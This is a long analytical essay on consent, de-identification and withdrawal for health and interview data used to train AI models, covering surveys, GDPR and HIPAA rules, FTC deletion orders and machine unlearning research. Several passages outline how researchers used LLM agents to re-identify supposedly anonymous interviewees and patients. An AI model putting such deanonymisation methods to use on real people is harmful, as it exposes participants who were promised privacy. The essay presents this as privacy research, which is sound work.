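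In the scenario study, people were less willing to take part if the researchers would never contact them about later uses. On average, they were as willing when researchers promised to inform them of those uses as when they could opt in or out. Alzughbi and colleagues suggest that such a promise puts the responsibility on researchers, who may be more careful if they know they will have to disclose what they do.

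However, when researchers would use identifiable conversations to improve a model's accuracy, people felt more comfortable and trusting if they could opt in than if they were only told about it. They also felt safer with an opt-in when data from studies about medical advice would improve the model. So people seem to want the most control over the sort of data that companies collect in health studies.

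Control over data sharing can also affect recruitment. Among the US adults whom Niño de Rivera and colleagues surveyed, 63% said they would trust researchers more if they could choose which outside groups received their data. With that choice, 52% said they would be more willing to participate and 4% less willing. Companies deciding whether to offer such choices should consider the participants they might gain as well as those they might lose.

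### From answers to behaviour

Most of these figures describe what people say they would do, and their actual choices can differ in either direction. A patient who says in a survey that she dislikes companies using her data may still sign a consent form at a busy reception desk, and someone who supports data sharing in principle may refuse when she sees that her own records are included.

People who left HUNT, a large Norwegian biobank, explain in *If you give them your little finger* that they felt the consent form set no real limits on research or commercial use. One had been willing to help with many kinds of research, but withdrew on realising that the researchers did not know what they would use the samples for. People who stayed had similar worries about the possible effects of commercial interests, but they judged broad consent differently. Staying in a biobank therefore does not prove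 that someone is happy about companies using it.

People who volunteer for surveys are unusual too. About 70% of the patients approached in Toronto agreed to take part, compared with only a third in the Netherlands. The Oxford researchers recruited partly from a register of people who had already offered to hear about research, and 73% of their participants had a chronic illness. People who distrust research are probably underrepresented in all three studies. But chronic illness can make people more worried about discrimination as well as more eager for new treatments, so it can bias the answers in either direction.

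The largest gap in the evidence concerns participants in AI companies' own studies. Nearly 81,000 people completed interviews with Anthropic's tool in December 2025, when its notice said that the interviews might help improve its models. Their participation is hard to interpret without knowing how many people saw the invitation and declined, how many read the notice, and what they took "improve our models" to mean. Anthropic could ask participants at the end of an interview whether they think the company may train a model on their answers and whether they would agree to that.

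### How far the evidence supports each view

Defenders of broad consent can cite majorities that prefer it and the 92.3% of Dutch patients who would give it after reading a form. But the Toronto figures show that this support may not extend to companies. The case for broad consent also depends on people understanding the kind of use they are agreeing to, and nearly half the Dutch readers didn't understand its scope. A form that names companies and a field of research would at least give people a better chance of understanding it.

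Advocates of separate consent for AI training can cite the fall from 81.6% to 55.3% in New York as evidence that disclosure can change decisions. The scenario study makes it difficult to claim that people object to training itself. Advocates could more safely argue that people care about a model's purpose, who profits from it and whether anyone can identify them, and that people can't weigh any of this unless the clause mentions training. Advocates would still need to show that people want a separate tick box and would not be satisfied with clear notice.

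Many people neither understand nor remember what they signed, so a signature alone offers little protection, as supporters of oversight argue. These supporters can also cite the 78.8% of the German public who approved of donating their health records anonymously for medical research, which Richter and colleagues present as an alternative to explicit consent. But few of these people would let industry use the data. Most Toronto patients wanted the hospital to ask them before even putting them on a contact list, and a committee's approval of a company's request does not give them that choice.

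## Whether de-identified data stays de-identified

Research rules protect a record less once its identifiers are gone, because they assume it no longer points to anyone. All three views of broad consent depend on that assumption. Defenders offer de-identification as one of the safeguards that participants agree to. Supporters of oversight rely on it when they claim that each person risks little. Critics who want separate consent for AI training have the most to lose from the assumption, because under the Common Rule a participant's refusal doesn't protect her record after someone has de-identified it. Anonymisation matters to participants too, and it affected their willingness more than any other feature in the scenario study by Alzughbi and colleagues.

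De-identification can fail because someone works out who a record is about. A model trained on the record may also reproduce part of it, which is a separate problem with different remedies.

### A list of identifiers or an expert's judgement

*Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to de-identify health records under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Under the Safe Harbor method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, dates, addresses and medical record numbers. Under the expert determination method, an expert certifies that the risk of re-identification is minimal, regardless of how the hospital reduced it. Mayo Clinic used this second method, hiring an outside expert to assess its records. HIPAA does not regulate data de-identified by either method, though a hospital may still have its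 own restrictions.

Safe Harbor is easy to apply and check, but details that are harmless separately can identify someone when combined. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of hospital discharge data from Washington State. The data contained the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no patient names or addresses. Researchers used news reports about 81 named patients to uniquely match 35 of them to their records.

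The last item on the Safe Harbor list is a catch-all for any other unique number, characteristic or code. Palacios and colleagues argue that it covers local details such as the abbreviation of a hospital's name, because a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date may together identify one child. A hospital that reads the catch-all this way has to judge what outsiders could find out, which is expert work it could otherwise avoid by using the list.

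### The European test

The GDPR has no list of identifiers to remove. Data counts as anonymous under its test if the chance that someone will identify a person by reasonably likely means is insignificant, even if it is not zero. The most detailed guidance is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted as a draft on 7 July. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final wording may differ.

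The draft has three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of details in the data belongs to only one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record to other data about the same person.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that general knowledge would not have told them, and that could affect her.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If they fail one, they need further analysis, because a record can be unique without anyone being able to tell whose it is.

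The assessment of whether data is anonymous takes account of cost, time and technology, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical protections but cannot replace them. As methods improve, anonymous data can become personal data again, but the Safe Harbor list stays the same.

The draft also tells organisations not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people can still be identified. By that standard, the phrase "de-identified from your user ID" in Anthropic's December notice would be hard to defend.

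Data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in coded form, without telling the people who wrote them. The court held that coded data are not always personal data for every recipient. If the coding prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may be anonymous for that recipient.

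However, in assessing the duty to inform people, the court took the SRB's perspective at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the people then, so it had to tell them about the recipient even if Deloitte could not identify them. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the reasoning to the GDPR.

When a European hospital sends coded heart recordings to a company that trains models for its own purposes, the GDPR may not apply to the training if the company has no realistic way to identify the patients. The company would then need neither their consent nor any other legal basis. The hospital would still have to tell patients who will receive their data, but the law might not require anyone to tell them anything more about it. A company that runs its own study and keeps the key to the code cannot benefit from the ruling in this way, because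 it can identify the participants.

### The published interviews

Anthropic removed some identifying details from its 1,250 interviews with professionals before publishing them on 4 December 2025. It had recruited the participants through crowdworker platforms. Within a day, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Anthropic that she could identify some of the participants.

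In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) describes trying to re-identify scientists from the 125 interviews. The AI interviewer had first asked each scientist to describe a recent research project, from the first idea to the final output. Li used one language model to find the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work and a second to search the web for publications that fitted the descriptions. She checked the second model's most confident matches by hand and accepted six. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

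The six matches are a quarter of the interviews Li tried to match and about 5% of those with scientists. A match doesn't always identify the speaker, since a paper may have several authors, but some of the six were to theses or dissertations, which have only one. The number could also grow, because in a seventh case the interviewee's main project was probably still under review, and Li found earlier papers apparently by the same team.

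In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method on 33 of the scientists. Their AI agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They had no list of true identities to check against, so they could not fully verify their result or Li's.

Scientists are probably easier to identify than most people, because they publish detailed accounts of their work. A trucking dispatcher who talks about a typical week leaves less to search for. Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, after removing direct identifiers from their profiles. It correctly identified 67%, but these users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were not trying to hide. The researchers think a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but AI makes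 the search cheap enough to repeat for thousands of people.

Being identified could hurt the scientists. Some criticised colleagues or expressed doubts about their own technical skills, and others described uses of AI that might break the rules of a journal or employer.

Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, explain the risk to participants, and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified on the dataset's page that the consent covered raw transcripts, but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. A spokesperson later said in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked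 by professor with an LLM* that Anthropic follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

Anthropic's reply is partly persuasive, because someone who agrees to publish a raw transcript has accepted more exposure than someone who was promised anonymity. But Anthropic has not published the full consent process, and the interviewer told participants from the general workforce that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic kept to the literal wording by attributing nothing to anyone, but a participant could easily have understood those words as a promise that nobody would know who she was.

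The advice not to share identifying information was also hard for the scientists to follow. They could hardly describe a research project from idea to publication without giving clues to their identity, and the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out more. Li told Northeastern University that people reveal themselves gradually in such conversations and may not realise how much they have said.

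Participants in later interviews who let Anthropic publish their "de-identified" responses under the March 2026 notice are relying on the redaction to work, so Anthropic can't treat it as a courtesy.

### Redacted hospital notes

Doctors' notes, like interviews, are free-form and include details that no list can fully anticipate. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), from Cornell Tech and Weill Cornell Medicine, tested redacted notes about heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell in New York. They trained one neural network to turn a redacted note into a list of numbers and another to do the same for a patient's profile, which could include age, sex and address. Training brought the two lists closer together when the note and profile belonged to the same patient. The system then matched each new note to the most similar profile in a database of several thousand patients.

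With little or no redaction, the system chose the right patient about 90% of the time. The best of three redaction tools masked everything it detected as identifying, which was more than 20% of the text, but the system still chose the right patient for 9% of notes. Random guessing would have been right for fewer than one in a thousand. In one case, age, sex and home city were enough to identify the patient, because no one else in the database matched all three.

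The researchers chose notes that contained many of the details in the patients' profiles, which made matching easier, so the 9% does not apply to hospital notes in general. They also needed the profiles and tens of thousands of other notes redacted by the same tool. A hospital employee might have all this, but a company that received only the notes would not. But the networks were tiny by current standards and read only the beginning of each note, so a larger system with the same information might do better.

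AI has also improved redaction since then. Palacios and colleagues compared eight language models with two purpose-built tools on 100 notes about children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital. Trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes, most of them dates. The purpose-built tools caught 76% and 80% of the identifiers, while the best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 96%. One of the purpose-built tools was at a disadvantage because it normally uses a list of each patient's known identifiers, and the researchers ran it without one.

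Even the best model missed an average of about two identifiers per note. Of the 211 it missed, 61 were local details such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of a building. When the researchers described such details in the instructions, the model missed only 13 of them. A hospital can therefore improve its redaction by including its own abbreviations in the instructions.

The annotators had also missed some identifiers. The language models removed 414 details that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who examined 49 of these found that all were genuine identifiers. A hospital that checks its software against human labels is therefore using an incomplete list of identifiers.

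A missed identifier does not necessarily reveal who the patient is, and Palacios and colleagues did not try to identify anyone. The two studies suggest that redaction makes it much harder to identify the patient from a note, but a hospital cannot promise that nobody will succeed.

### Heartbeats, glucose and retinas

Heart recordings can identify people even though, unlike notes, they contain no names or places to redact. For AI-READI, a US project building a large diabetes dataset for AI research, Hallaj and colleagues reviewed studies in which software tried to recognise people from measurements not usually regarded as identifying. The software recognised people from their electrocardiograms with 75% to 100% accuracy, depending on the device and the length and timing of the recordings. Accuracy reached 86% for continuous glucose readings and ranged from 95% to 99% for images of the retina.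 The review also reports high accuracy for wrist sensors like those in fitness trackers, even from short fragments of data.

These figures show that software can tell which recordings come from the same person, but not who that person is. Hallaj and colleagues call this "pseudo-reidentification". To identify the person, someone would need another recording from them with their name attached. The electrocardiogram databases in the studies contained no identifying information, so the researchers could not have named anyone from them.

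Accuracy may also be lower when the recordings are made years apart. An early electrocardiogram study compared recordings from a single visit. Retinas change with age, disease and treatment, and the American Academy of Ophthalmology advises against treating retinal images as biometric identifiers in clinical research.

Under the European draft, such recordings may fail No Record Isolation and still be anonymous if nobody can link them to a name. Whether anyone can depends on what other data exists. A participant in a heart study may keep wearing the same watch for years, so other recordings of her heartbeat could be stored under her name. Hallaj and colleagues consider re-identification by outsiders unlikely at present, but they list leaked datasets and companies that already hold people's identities as risks.

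AI-READI responds by controlling who gets the data. It keeps sex, race, postcodes, medications, genetic data and health records out of its public dataset, and anyone who wants them must sign a data-use agreement. Even users of the public data must verify their identity and promise not to re-identify anyone, and the project publishes their names and plans. It also adds a hidden mark to each user's files to trace leaks. These measures deter misuse, but a determined user could still try to match the recordings.

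### What a trained model may give away

A company can keep every record secure and still reveal something about participants through a model trained on those records. Training may fit the model so closely to an unusual or often repeated example that the model can later reproduce part of it. Someone may also be able to tell from a model's output that a particular person's data were in the training set. If all the participants in a study had the same illness, that alone would reveal the person's diagnosis.

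The EDPB does not assume that AI models are anonymous. It warns in its draft that people can extract data from supposedly anonymous models, or prompt a model with what they already know about someone to learn more. To check whether a model depends on a person's record, the EDPB describes training one version with the record and another without it, then trying to infer the same fact from both. If both versions predict equally well that a patient has diabetes, the model has learned something about people like her, but if only the version trained on her record can do so, the model is revealing information about her in particular.

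The percentages from Li, Lermen and Morris do not measure how often models reproduce their training data, because those researchers worked directly with the records, not with models trained on them. No single rate would apply to both a chatbot and a heartbeat detector. A chatbot trained on interviews produces text, so it could repeat a participant's sentence. The *RelCon* motion model does not generate recordings, and it has far too few parameters to store the roughly 770 billion sensor readings it processed in training. It might still reveal that someone took part, but it could not reproduce many people's records.

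Developers can reduce the risk before training by redacting the text and removing duplicates, since models are more likely to memorise passages they have seen many times. During training, they can use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the model and adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. This puts a mathematical limit on what the model can reveal about that person, but the noise usually makes the model less accurate, and accuracy may fall most for people with rare conditions. After training, developers can block outputs that copy long passages from the training data, and can offer the model as a service instead of publishing its parameters. Both steps make extraction harder, but they don't remove anything the model has memorised.

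Some dataset owners make users responsible for keeping the data de-identified. AI-READI's licence forbids models that memorise the dataset, and *OpenMHC* has a similar condition for generative models. Such conditions would protect participants better if they also required developers to run a specified test for memorisation and publish the result.

### Where the promise still fits

In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the US health secretary's advisory committee on research with human subjects (SACHRP) calls the value of de-identification "questionable" because people can combine datasets so easily. The committee recommends telling participants explicitly that removing identifiers no longer guarantees anonymity. It believes much AI research complies with the Common Rule without adequately protecting participants.

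SACHRP asked the secretary to consider whether participants and the public would still find identifiability useful for deciding whom federal rules protect, but did not declare it useless as an ethical line. It expressed clearer doubt that the distinction between private and public information was still "ethically meaningful".

One of SACHRP's arguments would apply even if re-identification were impossible. AI can infer sensitive facts about people from patterns in data, so researchers may in effect be able to study a person in detail without knowing her name. SACHRP also worried about harm to groups. If a model leads insurers to treat people from one neighbourhood as bad risks, those people are harmed even if the training data had no names. Identifiability therefore still helps estimate one kind of risk, but de-identification is a poor reason to stop asking for consent altogether.

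How far a company can promise that data will stay de-identified depends mostly on how much detail the data contains about each person and who can access it. The EDPB's draft treats detailed records of individuals as the riskiest and averages as generally safer. The table combines the draft's assessment with the evidence from the studies above.

| Data | What could identify someone | Does the promise fit? |
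|---|---|---|
| Averages and counts for large groups | Comparing several overlapping tables | Usually |
| Tick-box opinions without age, place or job | The same answers recorded elsewhere | Usually |
| A single reading that varies from day to day, such as a pulse rate | An unusual value, or a time and place | Usually |
| Long heart or glucose recordings, retinal images | Another recording with a name attached | Only with controlled access |
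| Doctors' notes | A rare diagnosis combined with dates and places | Only with controlled access |
| Long interviews | Descriptions of work and events that a web search can match | Not if the transcripts are published |
| Genetic data | The data themselves, which SACHRP regards as arguably identifying | No |

*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a review, discusses the UK's secure data environments, where controlled access goes beyond a contract and adds a second layer of protection to redacted notes. A company could reasonably promise a participant in a heart study that nobody will trace published averages to her. For five years of recordings from her watch, it could promise to remove her name, restrict who can use the recordings and forbid anyone to try to identify her, but it should also tell her that someone with another recording of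 her heart might still be able to do so.

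## When deletion stops being possible

A participant can usually leave a study whenever she likes, but leaving does not always remove her data. How much of her record anyone can still delete depends on what the organisation has already done with it. Some steps that protect her privacy, such as destroying the key that links her name to her coded record, also make the record harder to find and delete.

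Suppose a company runs a heart study that everyone joins on the same day. It destroys the key on day 30, shares the records with an outside company on day 60 and starts training a model on day 90. Four participants withdraw, on days 10, 45, 75 and 120, and each asks the company to delete everything it has about her.

### Four people who withdraw

The woman who withdraws on day 10 is in the best position. The study team can search for her record by name or, if a code has already replaced her name, have whoever holds the key look up the code. The team can then delete her recordings and survey answers, along with any backups. The GDPR entitles her to request a copy of her data before and after the deletion, so she can check that it happened. An empty reply to the second request is decent evidence, though a forgotten copy could still be on a researcher's laptop.

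By day 45 the record is unlinked: the company still has the second woman's heart recordings, but its staff have no list showing which of several thousand sets are hers. Nobody outside the company has a copy yet, so staff can still delete the whole record if she can help them find it. Otherwise, they cannot identify it to delete it, show it to her or confirm that it is gone.

On day 75 the outside company also has a copy. The study company can delete only its own copy and ask the outside company to delete the other. This works only if both companies use the same record numbers and their contract requires the outside company to comply. The participant could ask which company received her data and ask it to confirm the deletion in writing. If both companies find and delete her record within 15 days, it will never be used in the training.

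Publication would make deletion much harder. If a project registers every user, as *OpenMHC* does, its researchers can at least ask those users to delete their copies. Anyone could download the 1,250 interviews Anthropic published, and people would keep their copies even if Anthropic took the page down. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so a researcher who has released a dataset under one cannot withdraw permission from people who already have the data. A participant can check a public dataset for her own words more easily than a private one, but she can't search the copies other people have downloaded.

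By day 120 the company has probably finished its model. The motion model in *RelCon* took 24 hours to train, so a model of that size would be ready on day 91. If the company can find the fourth woman's record, it can delete the record from the dataset and keep it out of later models. But the finished model has already learned from that record, and its parameters contain no separate entry for her that the company could erase.

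She would also struggle to find out whether the model had learned from her record. Researchers have developed tests that guess this from how a model responds to a given example. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that such tests can't prove it, because an outsider can't see how the same model would have behaved without the example. A dated list of the records in each training run would be much better evidence, and an auditor could compare it with the list of withdrawals.

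Others may then build new models from the first one. A hospital might adapt it to its own patients, or a competitor might train a smaller model to imitate its outputs. The study company can delete its own model but not these, and the competitor may never have had any participant's record. A participant would have to learn that such models exist before she could ask anyone about them. New models within one company are easier to deal with, because the company can remove a record from its training data before reusing it.

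### Finding a record without its key

Destroying the key removes the easiest way to find a record, but there may be others. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that no longer needs to know whose data it holds does not have to keep identifying details just to answer requests. If it can demonstrate that it cannot identify someone, that person's rights of access, correction and erasure do not apply unless they supply extra information that identifies their record.

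The woman who withdrew on day 45 could tell the company her age, the hour she first put on the watch and the days she spent in bed with flu. Few other participants would match all three. She could also send a new recording of her heartbeat for software to compare with the old ones. The studies that Hallaj and colleagues reviewed suggest that this would often work.

A search like this can also find the wrong person. If the study has 10,000 records and the software wrongly matches one unrelated record in a thousand, it will return about ten wrong records along with the right one. Her age and the days she had flu would probably rule out most of them, but a careless company might delete someone else's data. She would also have to give the company more information about herself to get her data deleted, and some people would reasonably refuse.

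Text is easier to search. If Li could match published interviews to publications without a key, a scientist could find her own interview even faster by searching for a phrase she remembers using. A company that says it cannot find her transcript may mean only that it has no key and has not tried anything else. It would then still hold a transcript from which a stranger could recognise her. Under the GDPR, it would struggle to demonstrate that it can't identify her, because it could use the same tools as the stranger.

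Anthropic describes a similar difficulty on its help page about privacy requests, which covers personal details that appear incidentally in training material such as public websites. The company does not link these details to individuals, and warns that this limits its ability to find them. It asks people to send their name, email address, the prompt they used and a screenshot of the response that worried them. This request is in the spirit of Article 11, but it mainly helps people who have already seen the model reveal something about them.

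Anthropic can probably trace a participant's interview more easily while it is still linked to her user ID. Once Anthropic has removed that link, she may have to describe what she said so the company can find the interview.

### What European law requires after a withdrawal

Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Anything the organisation lawfully did before the withdrawal remains lawful. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on research, the organisation must stop the processing that relied on consent once a participant withdraws. Unless it has another legal basis for keeping the data, it must delete or anonymise them, and it should confirm the erasure to the participant.

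A company could try to get around this by destroying the key and calling the record anonymous, but an unlinked heart recording may still fail the European test for anonymity. The company could also try claiming another legal basis, such as the legitimate interests that Anthropic cites for its interviews.

She could then object, for reasons relating to her own situation, to the use that relies on legitimate interests, and ask for erasure if the objection succeeds. The Board gives the example of someone with a rare disease, who may be identifiable even in coded data. An organisation may reject the objection if it needs the data for research in the public interest.

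Article 17(3)(d) also allows an organisation to refuse erasure that would probably make scientific research impossible or seriously impair it. The European Data Protection Board reads this exception narrowly and expects organisations to consider each request individually. A study with many participants can usually lose one person's data without much harm. Refusal is easier to justify in a small study, or in one still tracking a trend over several years. In one of the Board's examples, a developer asks researchers studying the history of an open-source program to delete an entry that shows his former first name. They may refuse because their research depends on an accurate record of who wrote the software.

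A company that trains on tens of thousands of records would find the exception hard to use, because one participant's data are a small part of the total. It may have told participants this to reassure them. The expense of rebuilding a model is a stronger reason to leave the model unchanged than to keep a participant's record. The exception is also for scientific research, so it would not cover training that is only product development. An organisation that expects to rely on the exception should tell participants in advance.

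The right to erasure extends to a trained model only if the model contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it, directly or by querying it, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge each model separately, and they may expect more testing of a published model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

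If a model contains personal data, its developer needs a legal basis for continuing to use it. But the opinion's strongest remedies are for models developed unlawfully. A regulator can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If erasing only part is impossible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. The regulator may consider how serious the violation was, what erasure would cost, and whether retraining would be enough.

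The woman who withdrew on day 120 can't count on such an order, because her consent was still in force when training started on day 90. She might do better to argue that her consent never covered the training. If the form mentioned only "research and product improvement", the company may not have had valid consent to train a commercial model. Without that consent or another legal basis, the training was unlawful from the start.

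The opinion also covers organisations that acquire a model from its developer. Each organisation is responsible for its own use of personal data, so it should check where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. The EDPB notes that the developer may have to notify these organisations when it erases data it used unlawfully. This could help a participant whose data is in a model owned by a company she never dealt with, but only if the model still contains personal data.

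### What American rules let researchers keep

In the United States, researchers may generally keep and analyse data collected before a participant withdrew, even if the data identify the participant, according to FDAnews' *Sites May Retain, Analyze Data After Subjects Leave a Trial* (2010). *Guidance on Withdrawal of Subjects* (2010), from OHRP, the US health department office that oversees human research protections, applies to research that the department conducts or supports. It is advice except where it cites specific regulations.

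When a participant withdraws, new research activity has to stop. The NIH, the US government's medical research agency, tells study teams to stop giving the person experimental drugs, drawing their blood or getting new identifiable information from their medical records. The teams may still review the data they already have and check public records, for example to find out whether the person is alive.

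The rules are stricter for clinical trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In draft guidance from 2008, OHRP explained that data collected before a participant withdraws must stay in the trial database for the study to be scientifically valid. Consent forms cannot offer to remove those data, according to the University of Utah IRB's *Withdrawing from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials*.

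Researchers have a good reason to keep data from people who leave a trial. Suppose 100 people take a new drug and ten leave because it gives them severe headaches. If the researchers deleted those ten records, they would report that nobody had severe headaches. The same reasoning applies to a trial that tests whether a heartbeat detector works. It is a much less convincing reason to keep someone's recordings for training the next version of the detector. Deleting them might make the training data slightly less representative, but it would not hide a harmful result.

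Under HIPAA, a patient can revoke the authorisation that allowed a hospital to use her records for research. According to HHS, the hospital may still use what it obtained before then, as necessary to maintain the integrity of the study. Privacy World (2018) adds that revocation doesn't stop a recipient outside HIPAA that already has the data. If a hospital gives identifiable records to a technology company outside HIPAA on day 60, a patient who revokes her authorisation on day 61 may be too late, even though the company won't train anything until day 90.

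### Orders to destroy a model

US regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, finalised an order against Everalbum, the maker of the photo app Ever. Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

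In 2022 the FTC reached a settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its weight-management app for children. WW and Kurbo had to destroy personal information they had collected without the required parental notice and consent, unless parents later agreed to let them keep it. They also had 90 days to destroy any "affected work product" (models or algorithms developed even partly with the children's data) and to confirm in a sworn statement that they had done so.

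The Kurbo settlement is a weaker precedent than it looks, because there may have been no model to destroy. *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the FTC had not accused Kurbo of training algorithms on the data. The definition is still useful, because it would probably cover a model adapted from one trained on the children's data. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that only imitated the original model's outputs.

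The FTC now seems less willing to demand deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that such orders were common under former chair Lina Khan. Mark Meador, a current commissioner, called them "the more extreme measures" but did not rule them out. The FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion.

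In December 2025 the FTC also set aside an order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, because it considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation. The order concerned deceptive content, not deletion, but Inside Privacy reports that the FTC will review all its past orders for similar burdens.

Users' data can end up with a company they have never heard of. According to the FTC, the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to another company in 2014, with no contractual limits on how that company could use them. In March 2026 OkCupid and its affiliate Match settled with the FTC and promised not to misrepresent their privacy practices, but the settlement did not require anyone to delete anything.

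The recipient, Clarifai, had trained facial-recognition models on the photos. In April it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, and it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on the data, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Users have to rely on Clarifai's word that the models are gone, and the company did not answer when Reuters asked how many it had deleted or how long they had been in use. The deletion came 12 years after the transfer, so the models may already have served their purpose.

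In each of these cases, the FTC accused a company of deceiving users or breaking a children's privacy law. Someone who agreed to AI training and then changed her mind would have no such complaint unless the company broke a promise to delete her data.

### Removing one person's influence

The surest way to remove a record's influence from a model is to retrain the model without that record. This is practical for a small model, and a company could retrain one the size of *RelCon* every month. Retraining a large chatbot to remove one participant's data would be far too expensive. A company that says it cannot remove someone's data may therefore mean that removal is impossible at any reasonable cost, or only that it does not want to spend a day retraining the model.

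Machine unlearning aims to achieve the same result with less work. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into groups called shards, with each participant's data in only one shard. The developer trains a separate model on each shard and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. When a participant withdraws, the developer removes her data and retrains only the model for that shard. None of the models in use will then have learned from her data.

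The saving shrinks as more people withdraw. If there are S shards of equal size, a random withdrawal misses any particular shard with probability 1 − 1/S. The shard escapes all of k withdrawals with probability (1 − 1/S)^k, so the expected number of shards to retrain is about

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^k).

With 20 shards, one withdrawal requires retraining one shard, ten require retraining about 8, and 30 require retraining about 15.7. Handling 30 withdrawals together therefore takes about 79% of the work of retraining everything. Handling them one at a time takes 30 shard retrainings, which is one and a half times the work of a full retraining.

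More shards would reduce the work. With 200 shards, 30 withdrawals would affect about 28 of them, or 14%. But in a study of 10,000 people, each model would then learn from only 50 participants and would probably be less accurate. The developer also has to know which shard contains the person's data. In the heart study, sharding would do nothing for the woman who withdrew on day 120 unless she could help the company find her record.

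Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. A common one reverses the usual training on the unwanted records, so that the model gets worse at predicting them, while continuing normal training on other data to preserve the model's abilities. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the model can still contain information that it has stopped repeating.

A 2025 paper gives good reason to doubt these methods. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied unlearning to language models and then compressed them by storing each parameter less precisely, as developers often do to run models on cheaper hardware. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after it. Unlearning had changed the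 parameters so slightly that rounding them undid much of its effect.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested more directly whether the influence of data remains after unlearning. They put deliberately corrupted examples into the training data, so they knew what effects to look for, and then tried to remove those effects with several unlearning methods. The methods failed on both image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget. Some of the same methods had done well on tests of whether an outsider could tell that an example was in the training data, so passing that kind of test is not enough to show that the data's influence is gone.

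Corrupted examples are meant to have a strong effect. One person's ordinary heartbeats would have a much weaker one, so any remaining influence is less worrying but also harder to detect. A company that uses an approximate method could honestly tell a participant that it has tried to reduce her data's influence on the model, but not that it has removed that influence.

The EDPB suggests a more modest use of unlearning. People could report that a model has repeated or memorised their data, and the developer could reproduce the problem and test whether unlearning fixes it. This might help someone who finds a chatbot repeating her interview, but not a participant in the heart study, because a heartbeat detector doesn't output recordings.

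### What consent forms admit

Rutgers offers researchers the sentence "Once used to train AI, data typically cannot be withdrawn." This is blunter than the University of Kentucky's wording, that withdrawal "may not be possible", and more useful than saying nothing. But it doesn't distinguish between the trained model and the stored record. A participant who read it on day 120 might think withdrawing was pointless, although the company might still be able to keep her record out of later models. San Diego State University's template is clearer about this because it promises to remove withdrawn data from future AI processing where possible.

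All three sentences treat training as the point after which deletion is impossible. But in the heart study, deletion becomes difficult on day 30, when the company destroys the key. The Rutgers guide has a separate sentence about reusing data after researchers remove identifiers, but it covers further consent and doesn't mention withdrawal. A participant who read both sentences could reasonably believe she had until day 90 to withdraw her data.

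The companies' notices are less helpful. Apple at least discloses in its policy that it may keep using data it collected before a withdrawal. Anthropic doesn't mention withdrawal in its notices for December interviews and for sessions after 23 March 2026. In its general notice on model training, it describes people's rights as "limited" and requests about training data as complex to carry out. Neither company says in these documents when it will be too late to keep an interview participant's answers out of a model.

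A form for the heart study could explain it this way: "Until 30 June, you can ask us to delete your recordings. After that, we will destroy the list that links them to you, so we may be unable to find them. If we have already trained a model on them, deleting them will not change that model."

### Cut-off dates, trustees and delays

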